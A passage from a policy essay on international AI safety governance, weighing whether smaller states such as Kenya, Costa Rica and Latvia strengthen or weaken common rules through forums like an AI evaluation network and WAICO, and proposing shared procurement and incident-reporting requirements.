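Kenya's case is still a weak test, because a country can sign two sets of general principles without giving anything up. China became the first member to approve the WAICO agreement only in November, and Kenya has not yet had to choose between a WAICO standard and one from its other partners.

Confidential material could cause problems sooner. The network's members may want to share unpublished jailbreaks or test questions about weapons. The six of its ten members that signed the San Francisco Declaration might withhold such material from Kenya because of its ties to the Chinese-led WAICO, even if Kenya had never leaked anything. Kenya could reduce that risk by keeping a written list of who may see each file and by giving WAICO only material the network has already published.

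Kenya could usefully connect the network and WAICO through published material alone, though so far this is only a possibility. Tanzania, which also uses Kiswahili, belongs to WAICO but not to the network. Kenya could bring its fraud tests to a WAICO training course, where Tanzanian officials could learn to run them on both American and Chinese models. South Africa, Indonesia and Brazil could translate the same tests. If Chinese developers then fixed faults revealed by a test from the network, Kenya would have created a link between the two groups that neither Washington nor Beijing could easily arrange.

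### The case that sovereignty gets in the way

A government that insists on its own rules can weaken an international agreement during negotiations. Summit declarations need broad consent, so organisers tend to remove anything a participant might refuse. A declaration acceptable to the United States, China, Iran and 87 other governments is unlikely to require anyone to open a model to inspectors. Governments can also choose the forum with the weakest requirements. If the evaluation network required regular tests of public systems, a reluctant government could point to WAICO and say that it already cooperates on AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, warned in Geneva that developers may likewise move their work to countries with weaker oversight.

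Poorer governments may also see safety rules as a barrier that rich countries put up after building their own industries. In consultations before the UN Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first.

States' signing records give the veto argument only limited support. The clearest refusals came from the United States and Britain in Paris, and neither lacks capacity. The New Delhi text doesn't show who removed what, so large states, small states or the host could have weakened it. The UN avoided a veto by having its co-chairs write a summary that needed no signatures, but nobody has to act on that summary.

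The danger that governments will choose less demanding forums lies more in the future than in the present. Kenya and Kazakhstan haven't used WAICO to escape a testing duty, because the evaluation network imposes none and Pax Silica is about supply chains. If Costa Rica's proposal led to real duties, a government might well move to a forum without them. Large buyers could discourage this by asking every supplier for the same test results, whichever groups its home country had joined.

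Spending is better evidence for the critics' view than the consultation result. India's initial budget for AI trust and safety was roughly a fifteenth of the estimated cost of its two Sarvam models. Kenya has contributed staff and tests to the network, but its planned institute still lacks legal powers. These governments do spend more readily on building AI than on testing it. The consultation result is harder to interpret because it covers all governments, rich and poor, and "capacity" can include testers. Cai and Guan likewise argue that signatures matter less than the ability to evaluate models and regulate what the state buys.

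### The case that it helps

International rules need consent from the people they affect. The ITU argues that countries with advanced AI industries have written most of the existing frameworks, and that the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. Bogantes cited an estimate that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, have no meaningful part in the main AI governance discussions. If a Kenyan official helped write a reporting rule, she would know why it existed and could defend it to a reluctant minister. More countries might then follow the rule, leaving developers fewer places to avoid it. A large group of buyers could also press American and Chinese companies for the same evidence.

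States can adopt rules they had no part in writing, as many did when they modelled their data protection laws on the EU's. But these borrowed laws are weakest in enforcement, so helping to write a rule may matter less for getting it adopted than for making it one that a small regulator can apply. In Malawi, for example, a reporting form that takes a nurse five minutes will probably achieve more than an exact copy of a European one.

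The UN session offers some evidence that governments that insist on sovereignty can also want common rules. The Emirati adviser said respect for sovereignty was probably her country's most important principle. She also complained that when an AI system fails in one country, regulators elsewhere have no reliable way to learn from it, and she favoured making a few important components compatible. Costa Rica and Latvia, two of the smaller states present, made some of the session's most concrete proposals.

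Latvia's delegate raised a problem that came directly from model-building. Developers gathering data for an open European language model had to filter out millions of articles from a coordinated disinformation network. The same articles could distort any model trained on the open web, but the delegate said there was no channel for warning other developers. A country that only rented foreign models would have been less likely to find the articles. Nigeria or Kazakhstan would find such work harder than Latvia, which is an EU member with European funding. Still, a team collecting Hausa or Kazakh text could run into the same kind of material.

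Small states have had less success in putting pressure on the United States and China. They have won concessions in bilateral talks, as Zambia did when it removed patient data from its health agreement with the United States, but they have won no visible concessions on frontier AI. The United States sent a working-level official to the UN Dialogue, and Washington and Beijing later arranged their own incident channel, which gives no one else a right to its warnings. Chatham House doubts that the UN process can bind either power and expects it to be more useful for connecting other countries' rules.

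Those countries can start by setting common requirements for the AI they buy. Kenya, Tanzania and South Africa could each require suppliers of medical AI to report incidents on the same form and provide results from the same published tests. Each country would keep its own laws and could still refuse the product. An American or Chinese company would then have to give all three the same evidence, whatever its government thought of WAICO or Pax Silica.
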